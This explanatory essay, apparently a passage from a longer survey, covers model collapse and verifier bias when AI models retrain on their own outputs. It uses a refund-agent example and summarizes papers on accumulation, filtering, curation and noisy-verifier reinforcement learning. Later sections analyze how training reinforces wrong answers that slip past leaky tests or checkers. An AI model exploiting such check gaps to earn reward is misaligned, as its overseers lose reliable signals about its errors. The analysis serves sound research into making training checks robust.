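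Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this limit for linear regression. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends it to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, when the samples are large. In terms of efficiency, the limit means that the accumulated data remain at least 61% as informative as the original data alone, however many rounds of synthetic data the shop adds. This is reassuring about collapse, but it also means the shop would have done better to throw away the unchecked outputs and keep its first model.

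The limit also depends on the errors being random. If every batch is off in the same direction, the errors add up directly, as $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, which has no upper limit. This is why the rounding reviewer's bias kept growing at $s = 1$ even when the shop used all its data. Accumulation therefore protects the shop much better from random sampling error than from a model that consistently counts the 30 days from the wrong date.

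Accumulating data also doesn't work equally well for every model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image generator on an accumulating set of face pictures, its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rare. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions. A company may also not be able to afford to train on everything it has kept. When Dey and Donoho simulated training on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data, the error was higher than with all the data, and they couldn't tell whether it would level off.

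### What counts as collapse?

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the error to grow without limit, others count any increase, and still others concern lost variety, lost rare cases or invented content. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept an image generator's real training data and added synthetic images each round. The generator's error score doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that real data only delay the decline, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

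*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating the problem, where the error levels off, and preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first. Earlier studies had achieved prevention with a verifier or fresh real data, but no known method had done so using only the model's own outputs. Prevention is the more useful standard for a correction loop, since a shop that retrains its agent presumably wants it to improve.

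Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming experiments are unrealistic because AI companies don't delete their data after every round. Companies add to their datasets and try to improve the quality of what they add. Meta, for example, used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for the third. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore think the widely predicted catastrophe is avoidable, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

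Their argument is about training large models on web data, and it is weaker for correction loops because a shop that fine-tunes its agent on last month's decisions does replace its data. Starting each time from the same pre-trained model limits how far the agent can drift. Correction loops are also safer than most collapse experiments in one respect. Shumailov's and Alemohammad's models generated whole texts and images, but the refund agent's requests come from real customers, so they stay as varied as ever and only the agent's decisions can drift.

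### Adding some human labels

Most loops also receive some new information from people. Alemohammad and colleagues found that quality and variety stop declining when each round includes enough fresh real data. Where they settle depends on the mix of real and synthetic data and $\lambda$, but not on how good the first model was. A moderate amount of synthetic data could even help by passing on what earlier models had learned from real data that was no longer available.

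More recent work confirms that the proportion of real data matters but doesn't agree on a safe one. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that avoiding collapse requires a lasting, non-negligible share of real data, and a result that collapse can persist even when real and generated data are mixed. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes image generators that receive a fixed share of fresh data in every round, and finds that one of the four errors it studies is enough to make them drift from the real data.

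*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a setting closer to the refund shop, in which the inputs are always real and only some of the labels come from the model. A model first trains on $n_0$ examples labeled by people. In each round, people label $m$ new examples, the current model labels $k$ more, and a new model trains on all the examples collected so far.

To follow a bias through this process, Taori and Hashimoto choose a statistic $\phi$, such as the share of late deliveries that end in refusal. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's own outputs have nearly the same average value of $\phi$ as its training data:

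$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x, f(x))\big]\Big| \le \delta$$

Here $y$ is the label in the training data and $f(x)$ is the label from the model. The condition has to hold however the inputs are labeled, because the labels change from round to round. It doesn't require the model to be accurate, only that training adds no more than $\delta$ to the bias already in the data. If $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's bias relative to the human labels never exceeds

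$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

This is the factor $1/(1-s)$ from the scratched-goods example, with $s = k/(m+k)$ as the share of new labels that come from the model. To see why, suppose the dataset has settled with an excess bias of $b$. The model's outputs then have an excess of $b + \delta$. They make up a share $s$ of the new data, and the human labels have no excess, so $b = s(b + \delta)$. Solving for $b$ gives the model an excess of

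$$b + \delta = \frac{\delta}{1-s} = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The refund shop reviews 200 decisions a week and leaves 800 unread, so $s = 0.8$ and the factor is 5. If training makes the agent refuse refunds for late deliveries 2 percentage points more often than they are refused in its training data, the loop can raise that gap to 10 points. With no human labels, $m$ is zero and there is no bound.

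Five is also the best case, because it holds only if the 200 reviewed decisions are all correct. But the reviewer misses a quarter of the agent's errors, and sees the agent's answer before judging it.

### Nurses and doctors

The effect depends largely on how the model chooses a label when it is uncertain. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. In the training data, two thirds are nurses. A model that always picks the likeliest label calls every one of them a nurse. If those labels make up 80% of the new data, the share of nurses in the dataset rises from 67% towards 93%. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to their probability calls two thirds of the women nurses, so the share stays the same.

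But random labels are right only 56% of the time $\left(\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right)$, compared with 67% for always answering "nurse". The most accurate labels for individual pictures therefore distort the dataset as a whole. A shop could not reasonably decide refunds at random, but it could leave uncertain decisions out of training.

Some models behave like samplers even though they always choose the top label. Taori and Hashimoto rely on earlier evidence that classifiers trained to fit their data perfectly tend to reproduce the proportions of labels in that data, including for cases they can't tell apart. So they expected such models to remain fairly stable, and tested this in three experiments.

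### Higher accuracy, more bias

The first experiment used small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with dogs making up half of them. The model started with 50,000 pictures and received 5,000 more in each of 90 rounds:

| New labels that came from the model | Change in accuracy | Change in share of pictures labeled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.4 points | +0.3 points |
| 80% | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |

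The model became more accurate because it had ten times as much data by the end, but the bias grew too, so a company that monitored only accuracy would have seen steady improvement. Both changes were small, and the bias stayed well below the theoretical limit, partly because $\delta$ shrinks as the dataset grows. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each model on only 50,000 pictures from the growing dataset, the bias increased more and came closer to the limit.

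Gender bias grew much more in the second experiment, where a model labeled the people and objects in photographs of activities such as cooking. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, with an average of 70%. The first model labeled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the distortion therefore came from the first round of training, before any feedback. With $\delta$ at 20 points, the theoretical limit was above 100% in both cases, so it indicated only possible instability. In activities where most people were men, the model's labels shifted toward men, and by the end it labeled fewer than 10% of the people as women.

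The third experiment had GPT-2 complete sentences from the web, many of them toxic, with the model writing 80% of the new completions. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more likely words, with beam search, which looks for the likeliest completion overall. After 13 rounds:

| | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5% → 14.5% | 14.5% → 11.5% |
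| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 5.7 |

Feedback didn't make the models more toxic. The original data were 23% toxic, and with beam search the model's toxicity fell further below that level. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks because repetitive completions often contained many of them, and this form of repetition more than doubled with beam search. It exceeded the theoretical limit they had calculated from the first model's error alone. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search to generate their training text, so beam search may explain part of the decline they observed.

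Taori and Hashimoto then tried to make beam search behave more like sampling by training the model for five times as long, until it nearly memorized its data. This cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of the model's five-word sequences now appeared word for word in its training data.

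## Where does training end up if the verifier is biased?

A model that retrains on its own unchecked outputs gets no new information about what is right. A verifier adds some in every round, which can improve the model. But the model also learns the verifier's mistakes, and if the loop runs long enough, its outputs can end up matching the verifier's judgments even where those are wrong.

### Discarding a bad output or replacing it

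Most research on this question studies a cycle in which the model generates outputs, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones. In the refund shop, by contrast, the reviewer replaces each rejected decision, and the shop trains on the replacement.

The reviewer replaced 21 of the 200 decisions, 6 of them wrongly. Discarding those 21 cases would reduce the share of errors from 5.5% to 2.8%, but it would also remove most of what the agent needs to learn. Of the agent's 20 mistakes, only the 5 that the reviewer missed would remain in the data, and they would not be marked as wrong. Keeping the replacements retains all 20 cases, 15 of them with the right decision.

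Discarding works better when a model can produce many different answers to the same question. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of them, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%. A verifier that recognizes good answers can therefore select training data that the model could not select alone.

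### How a filter moves the model

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyze the discarding cycle for a linear model:

$$y = x^\top \theta^\star + \xi$$

Here $\theta^\star$ is the true parameters and $\xi$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The first estimate of $\theta^\star$ comes from real data. In every later round, the current model generates new values of $y$, and the next estimate uses only the values that the verifier accepts.

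The verifier has its own idea of the parameters, $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center. It accepts an example if

$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

so $y$ has to be close to the value the verifier would expect. The constant $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$, and $r$ determines its selectivity: the smaller $r$ is, the fewer examples pass. The verifier answers only yes or no and never reveals $\theta_c$. Even so, repeated filtering transfers $\theta_c$ to the model. Yi and colleagues prove that for some $\rho$ below 1,

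$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

where $D_k$ is the average squared distance between $\theta_c$ and the estimate after $k$ rounds, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n_k$ is the number of accepted examples per direction. The factor $\rho^2$ shrinks the distance in every round. The last term is sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model then converges to $\theta_c$, and the true parameters don't appear in the formula at all.

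In the scratched-goods example, suppose the fair refund averages \$20, but the reviewer thinks the average should be \$21 and accepts any suggestion within \$10 of that, from \$11 to \$31. The agent's suggestions have a standard deviation of \$5. If they average \$18, the lower limit is \$7 away and the upper limit is \$13 away, so the reviewer rejects more low suggestions than high ones. The accepted suggestions average about \$18.74, and the next agent learns that average. The average keeps rising until it reaches \$21, where the two limits are equally far away and the reviewer rejects as many low suggestions as high ones.

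A stricter or more lenient reviewer would have different limits with the same midpoint. Selectivity therefore changes how fast the agent gets there, but not where it ends up:

| Reviewer accepts suggestions within | Share of the gap to \$21 left after each round | Rounds to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| \$5 | 29% | 2 |
| \$10 | 77% | 9 |
| \$15 | 97% | 86 |

These rates apply close to \$21, and the gap closes slightly faster farther away. In the bottom row, the reviewer rejects fewer than one suggestion in a hundred, but the agent still eventually adopts the reviewer's figure. The same happens in the loop where a reviewer averages a belief of \$21 with the agent's suggestion, although here the reviewer never writes down a number.

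The result depends on having both an upper and a lower limit. Yi and colleagues prove that with only an upper limit, the estimate eventually falls below any given level. For example, a reviewer who objected to overpayments but never to underpayments would push refunds down for as long as the loop ran.

### Early gains from a biased verifier

A biased verifier can still help at first, because filtering removes some of the model's random error. Yi and colleagues split the squared error after one round into three parts:

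- The synthetic variance comes from generating a limited number of outputs, and disappears as that number grows.
- The verification variance is the part of the first model's random error that survives the filter.
- The verification bias is the squared average shift that the filter causes.

Suppose the shop's first agent learned from 100 real refunds, so its average is typically off by 50 cents. It then generates so many suggestions that the synthetic variance is negligible. With an unbiased reviewer and a \$10 margin, one round reduces the typical error to about 39 cents. If the reviewer's center is \$1 too high, the filter raises the average by about 23 cents, but the total error still falls to about 45 cents. The shop would see an improvement and might reasonably continue. After many more rounds, the error would be \$1, twice the original 50 cents.

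A larger initial error makes the early gains more impressive. Measure everything as the difference from the fair price, so the truth is 0. The verifier's center is at +1, the agent starts at −2, and each round leaves 80% of the gap to the center. After $k$ rounds the agent's error is

$$e_k = 1 - 3 \times 0.8^k$$

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
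| Error (\$) | −2.00 | −1.40 | −0.92 | −0.54 | −0.23 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.50 | +0.68 | +0.97 |

For five rounds, the agent gets closer to the fair price, until it is only 2 cents off. Then it moves away again and approaches an error of \$1. This happens without any change to the loop, because the agent moves towards the reviewer's figure in every round, and the fair price lies between its starting point and that figure.

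Early results can even favor the worst verifier. The next table uses the same starting point and speed but different centers:

| Verifier's center | Error after 2 rounds | Error after 5 rounds | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unbiased) | −\$1.28 | −\$0.66 | \$0 |
| +1 | −\$0.92 | +\$0.02 | +\$1 |
| +4 | +\$0.16 | +\$2.03 | +\$4 |
| −4 | −\$2.72 | −\$3.34 | −\$4 |

After two rounds, the most accurate agent is the one whose verifier is wrong by \$4. A company that compared verifiers in a short trial would choose that verifier.

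Yi and colleagues distinguish three long-term outcomes. With an unbiased verifier, the model keeps improving and converges to the truth. With a mildly biased one, it improves at first, then levels off or gets worse. With a strongly biased one, it ends up worse than it started. Whether a bias is mild or strong also depends on how accurate the model already is, so a better model needs a more accurate verifier. For example, a bias of \$1 leaves the agent that started \$2 off better than before, but it doubles the error of the agent that started 50 cents off.

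### Handwritten digits and news summaries

To test the theory on images, Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. The verifier was a second network, trained with up to 60,000 real images to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the generator trained on the 10% of its images of each digit that the verifier scored as most realistic.

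With the strongest verifier, the generator's FID score improved quickly and then leveled off, with a best score of 21.17. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The same kind of generator scored 17.56 when it trained on all 60,000 real images. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the score leveled off earlier or even got worse, and without any filter the digits degraded badly.

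A second measure tracked how poorly the generator accounted for real digits it had not seen. This improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. The pictures kept getting sharper throughout, so looking at them alone would not have revealed the decline. Yi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the verifier, which judged how real a digit looked and did nothing to preserve variety.

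When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID score. This fits the theory, because the verifier had no information that the generator lacked.

The experiment with text had a much better verifier. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of the XSUM collection of news articles and summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized the training articles, and the verifier ranked its summaries by how many words they shared with summaries written by people. The model then trained on the top eighth. Its scores rose over the early rounds and then stabilized, whereas without filtering they stayed near their starting level. But the verifier was effectively an oracle, since it had a human summary of every article, and anyone with those summaries could train on them directly. The experiment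 shows that good selection helps, but it doesn't test what a biased verifier does over many rounds.

### When most of the accepted labels are right

Feng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect verifiers. They study a single round of retraining in which every label is either right or wrong. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's labels that are wrong, $\phi$ the probability that the verifier keeps a right label, and $\psi$ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. As the amount of data grows without limit, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if

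$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and completely wrong if $p$ is above $p_\star$. The condition is equivalent to $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, meaning that most of the labels that pass are right. The refund reviewer keeps 97% of right decisions and 25% of wrong ones, so $p_\star$ is about 79%. By this formula, the agent could make the wrong decision three times out of four and still produce a perfect successor.

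This conflicts with the result of Yi and colleagues mainly because the tasks differ. A model choosing between two labels can still choose correctly when a minority of its training labels are wrong, but every error shifts a model's estimate of an average. Yi and colleagues also object that Feng and colleagues treat mistakes as random noise in the labels. In the refund shop, the mistakes concern late deliveries, and most of the accepted decisions about late deliveries could be wrong even if the overall figures look safe.

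In the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues could control the verifier exactly. A new network trained on 10 million unchecked predictions did worse than the network that had generated them, but with a perfect verifier its accuracy nearly doubled. Even a verifier that kept every good prediction and about 54% of the bad ones was roughly enough for the new network to match the generator.

When Llama-2 wrote news summaries, selection by a fine-tuned Llama-3 worked no better than random selection, although Llama-3 was the better summarizer. Selection by Llama-2 itself worked better, probably because it favored articles that were easy to learn from. A model's skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to how well it can check another model's work.

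### Weak answers with a perfect check

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can become almost perfect even if most of the outside data are wrong. In each round, the model tries every question several times, and an exact check keeps its correct answers. A weak labeler, possibly a person, then answers the questions the model failed. These answers go into the training data unchecked, but at least a share $\beta$ of them must be correct. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

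If the weak answers have a suitably small weight in training, the number of rounds needed to reduce the error rate to $\varepsilon$ is at most about

$$\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon) + 2}{\beta} + 1$$

With a labeler who is right one time in ten, the model reaches 99% accuracy within 74 rounds. With 1,000 questions, this requires the model to try each one about 156 times per round. Once the labeler has answered a question correctly, the model will sometimes reproduce that answer. The check accepts it and adds it to the data again in every later round. Wrong answers never pass the check and gradually lose influence.

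The guarantee depends on the check having no false positives. If the check accepted a wrong answer, the same process would amplify that answer. The labeler also has to be right on a share $\beta$ of whatever questions remain. If the only questions left concern late deliveries and the labeler always gets those wrong, $\beta$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

Amin and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school math problems with known answers:

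| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% |
| Model's own answers unchecked, five rounds | 15.3% |
| Only correct answers, five rounds | 37.1% |
| Correct answers plus weak labels, five rounds | 44.6% |

The weak labels came from the original model, which was allowed a limited number of extra attempts at the hard problems. In this version, the answer key was also used to remove wrong attempts whenever at least one was right. In a programming test, the weak labels were not clearly better than filtering alone.

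### Corrections that aim at the right target

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, study replacement instead of discarding. In their theory, correcting the outputs of a model $p_\theta$ changes their distribution to

$$\frac{p_\theta + \gamma\, p_{\theta^\star}}{1+\gamma}$$

where $p_{\theta^\star}$ is the best model of its kind and $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction. At $\gamma = 1$, half of the corrected data effectively come from the best possible model. Gillman and colleagues prove that stronger correction makes the loop more stable around that model, provided that it starts nearby and the share of synthetic data is not too large. In the terms of Yi and colleagues, the theorem assumes that the verifier's bias is zero.

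Their experiments used a noisier corrector. A model generated human movements from written descriptions, and a physics simulator replaced each movement with the closest physically possible one. The simulator can correct a foot that sinks into the floor, but it can't check whether the movement matches the description. When each of 50 rounds used 64 real movements and 64 synthetic ones, the model trained without correction collapsed. The model trained with correction eventually performed about as well as one that kept training on the real movements alone.

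The real movements stayed in the training data throughout, which also limits the harm a biased corrector can do. If half of the refund data averaged the fair \$20 and the reviewer corrected the other half to an average of \$21, the agent would settle at \$20.50. In the loop that Yi and colleagues study, real data enter only at the start, so nothing offsets the verifier's bias.

### When the verifier picks favorites

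A verifier can also select what people like best instead of what is good enough. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model users who see $K$ images, choose one, and so determine what the next model trains on. If $r(x)$ measures how much users like image $x$, then with many candidates the next model's distribution is

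$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

Each round multiplies the odds in favor of the more popular output. Suppose the refund agent at first offers partial refunds and replacement parts equally often. Both are fair, but reviewers are 10% more likely to pick a refund. After 25 rounds, 92% of the offers are refunds, and after 50 rounds, 99% are, even though no reviewer wanted to eliminate replacement parts.

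Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises to its maximum while its variance falls to zero. In an experiment with ten classes of small pictures, they favored those that a classifier labeled as airplanes, and the generator ended up producing almost nothing else. In another run, they favored pictures that the classifier identified confidently, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly unequal in size, because some are easier to recognize than others.

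Yi and colleagues could not have found this loss of variety in their linear model, because the model keeps the spread of the outputs fixed. If the refund agent also relearned the spread of its suggestions from the accepted ones, one round with a \$10 margin would reduce the standard deviation from \$5 to about \$4.40.

Real data help here too. When they made up two thirds of the training set, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee for such mixtures requires the curated share to be below $1/K$, or a quarter if users choose among four pictures. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect a loop from users who deliberately select bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's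 preferences change along with the model. The loop can then converge to different outcomes, and the preferences themselves may drift.

### Stricter checks and missed errors

How selective the verifier is can also affect whether retraining corrects the error, not only how fast. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a linear model with an unbiased verifier that accepts any output within a fixed distance of the truth. If the outputs vary enough and enough of them are accepted, retraining all the parameters shrinks the initial error by a constant factor each round, much as Yi and colleagues found. But if the model gives almost the same answer every time it gets a question, a strict verifier mainly selects questions the model already answers well, and the error hardly changes. An agent that refused every late delivery would have this problem,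 because the verifier could reject its refusals but would have no approvals to accept.

Stricter checking can increase the error when training updates only some of the parameters, as many fine-tuning methods do. The error first falls and then rises as the check gets stricter, because fewer examples pass and the parameters that aren't updated still contain their old mistakes.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, examine a loop closer to the refund shop, in which a stronger model checks a cheaper one and replaces the answers it rejects. If the cheaper model trains only on the replacements, it gets no corrections for the errors that the checker accepts. Rajput and colleagues therefore predict that its error rate will level off near

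$$q_0\beta_0$$

where $q_0$ is the initial error rate and $\beta_0$ is the share of errors that the checker misses. For the refund agent, this is 10% of 25%, or 2.5%. They expect a higher floor if the accepted answers also go into the training data, as they do in the shop.

They could confirm this floor only in a simulation, because fine-tuning on the replacements made every real model they tried worse. In one run on school math problems, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the rate calculated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3%. The error rates might change differently in another run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance variation in training.

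The same verifier missed 12% of the errors made by a model with 0.5 billion parameters but 55% of those made by one with 14 billion, because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. If retraining made a model more capable in the same way, a verifier that was adequate in the first round could miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

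## Do repeated verifier mistakes do more harm than random ones?

Suppose two reviewers each accept a quarter of the refund agent's wrong decisions. The first gets tired and misses errors at random. The second is careful but always accepts a refusal that counts the refund window from the order date. They have the same error rate, but their mistakes can affect training differently, especially if the shop uses their verdicts as rewards. The agent then tries several answers to each request and shifts towards the ones that pass.

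### Comparing answers within a group

Most open reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check such as an answer key or a set of software tests. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
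3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$, which gives the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

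### When a noisy verifier still teaches

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when the verifier makes random mistakes. Let TPR be the probability that it accepts a correct answer (the true positive rate) and FPR the probability that it accepts a wrong one (the false positive rate). Their difference is known as Youden's index:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

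If a share $p$ of the model's answers to a question is wrong, the average reward is

$$q = (1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR} + p\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{TPR} - Jp$$

A correct answer earns $Jp$ more than this on average, and a wrong one earns $J(1-p)$ less, so the gap between them is $J$. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ makes the gap in advantage $J/\sigma$.

This gap affects $p$ through two factors of $p(1-p)$. The first appears because the model can learn only from a contrast between right and wrong answers, and the second because a probability near 0 or 1 is hard to move. With learning rate $\eta$, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

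$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction:

- If $J > 0$, wrong answers gradually disappear.
- If $J = 0$, there is no systematic change.
- If $J < 0$, wrong answers take over.

For example, a verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$. When half of the model's answers are wrong, the average reward is $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ and $\sigma$ is about 0.5. The gap in advantage is therefore about 1, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so the model learns about half as fast.

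Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but does not change where it ends. They estimate that $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the training needed, but solving the equation shows that the delay grows as the model improves. Reducing wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 2.3 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 1% takes about 4.6 times as long. When 1% of answers are wrong, this verifier rejects about 20% of all answers, and only 3% of the rejected ones are wrong.

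Comparing rewards within a group tolerates more errors than training on every answer that passes. In the single round of filtered retraining that Feng and colleagues analyze, the same verifier would be good enough only if fewer than 73% of the labels were wrong. With group comparison, correct answers become more likely even if most accepted answers are wrong, because correct answers pass more often than average. But the model must already get the question right occasionally, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

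### The experiment with code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. They trained it on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps and used random numbers to corrupt the verdicts of a much better check. Each setting had five runs:

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
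|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results clearly support a boundary at $J = 0$. They don't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because the runs ended while the noisy models were still behind. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was much faster than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues think overlong answers may have contributed, because the software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit.

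In the two rows with $J = 0.3$, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The difference comes from $\sigma$ in the equation. When 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones rewards about three quarters of all answers, and most of those rewards go to wrong answers. A verifier that rejects every wrong answer and 70% of correct ones gives few rewards, all to correct answers, and the gap in advantage is more than twice as large.

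### What an average J hides

The derivation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept every wrong answer to a question. The refund reviewer's overall $J$ is about 0.72, because he accepts 97% of right decisions and 25% of wrong ones. But if he accepts any decision on late deliveries that cites a date, both rates are 100% for those requests, so $J$ is 0 and training doesn't move the agent towards the right answer. If he also overturns correct refunds because he counts from the order date himself, $J$ is −1 for late deliveries, and training makes the agent worse at them while it improves on other requests.

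The assumption can also fail within a single question, as when a verifier accepts one particular wrong answer every time. Rad and colleagues don't analyze this case, but their model implies that the wrong answer would earn the same reward as a correct one, so the reward couldn't separate them.

Suppose 50% of the model's answers are correct, 10% contain the same error, which always passes, and 40% contain other errors, which never do. One wrong answer in five passes, so $J$ is 0.8 and the formula predicts that all the errors will disappear. Now suppose that each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on how often it passes, as in one version of the model. The other errors disappear, but the correct answer and the repeated error keep their ratio of five to one:

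| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50% | 83% |
| Error that always passes | 10% | 17% |
| Other errors | 40% | 0% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| $J$ | 0.8 | 0 |

Accuracy has risen, and the repeated error has also become more common. The verifier hasn't changed, but $J$ has fallen to zero because the only wrong answers left are ones it accepts. If the verifier also rejected one correct answer in five, the repeated error would earn more reward on average than correct answers and eventually replace them, even though $J$ would start at 0.6.

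In the standard version of GRPO, when two answers earn the same reward, the probability of the more common one grows faster. Rad and colleagues prove that the initially most common correct answer eventually crowds out the other correct ones. The same reasoning implies that a wrong answer the verifier always accepts will disappear if it starts out rarer than the correct answer, and take over if it starts out more common.

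*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, the expected reward depends only on how often answers pass, not on how many of the accepted answers are wrong. Keeping better training records doesn't help, because no program can tell from the prompts, answers and verdicts alone whether some accepted answers were wrong. These records would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

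They also derive when accepted errors become a larger share of accepted answers. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, and let $h$ be the current share of errors among accepted answers. That share grows if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors, and do so more strongly. For instance, learning to cite dates might help the refund agent justify valid refusals, but help it justify invalid ones even more. The second term is never negative and increases with $h$, so it further reinforces errors that are already common.

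### Real tests with real gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much such repeated errors matter in practice. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. MBPP+, an extended version, adds about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems in five pairs of 400-step runs, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward.

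The extra tests then scored both sets of models on 292 new problems. Models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower, and chance variation between runs could hide a true gap of at most about 0.75 points. During training, however, their rewards were 8.37 points higher than those of the other models.

About 9% of the answers that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these apparent false positives and found that 47.57% were wrong, with a plausible range of 36% to 61%. The rest had other explanations, such as an extra test that rejected correct code. So only about 4% of all rewarded answers were confirmed to be wrong, which helps explain why the damage was small.

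These errors were concentrated in a few problems. In about 12% of the groups where at least one answer passed, every passing answer was a false positive, so training reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded answers did not grow over the 400 steps. It also did not grow over 800 steps in a follow-up with two other small models, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

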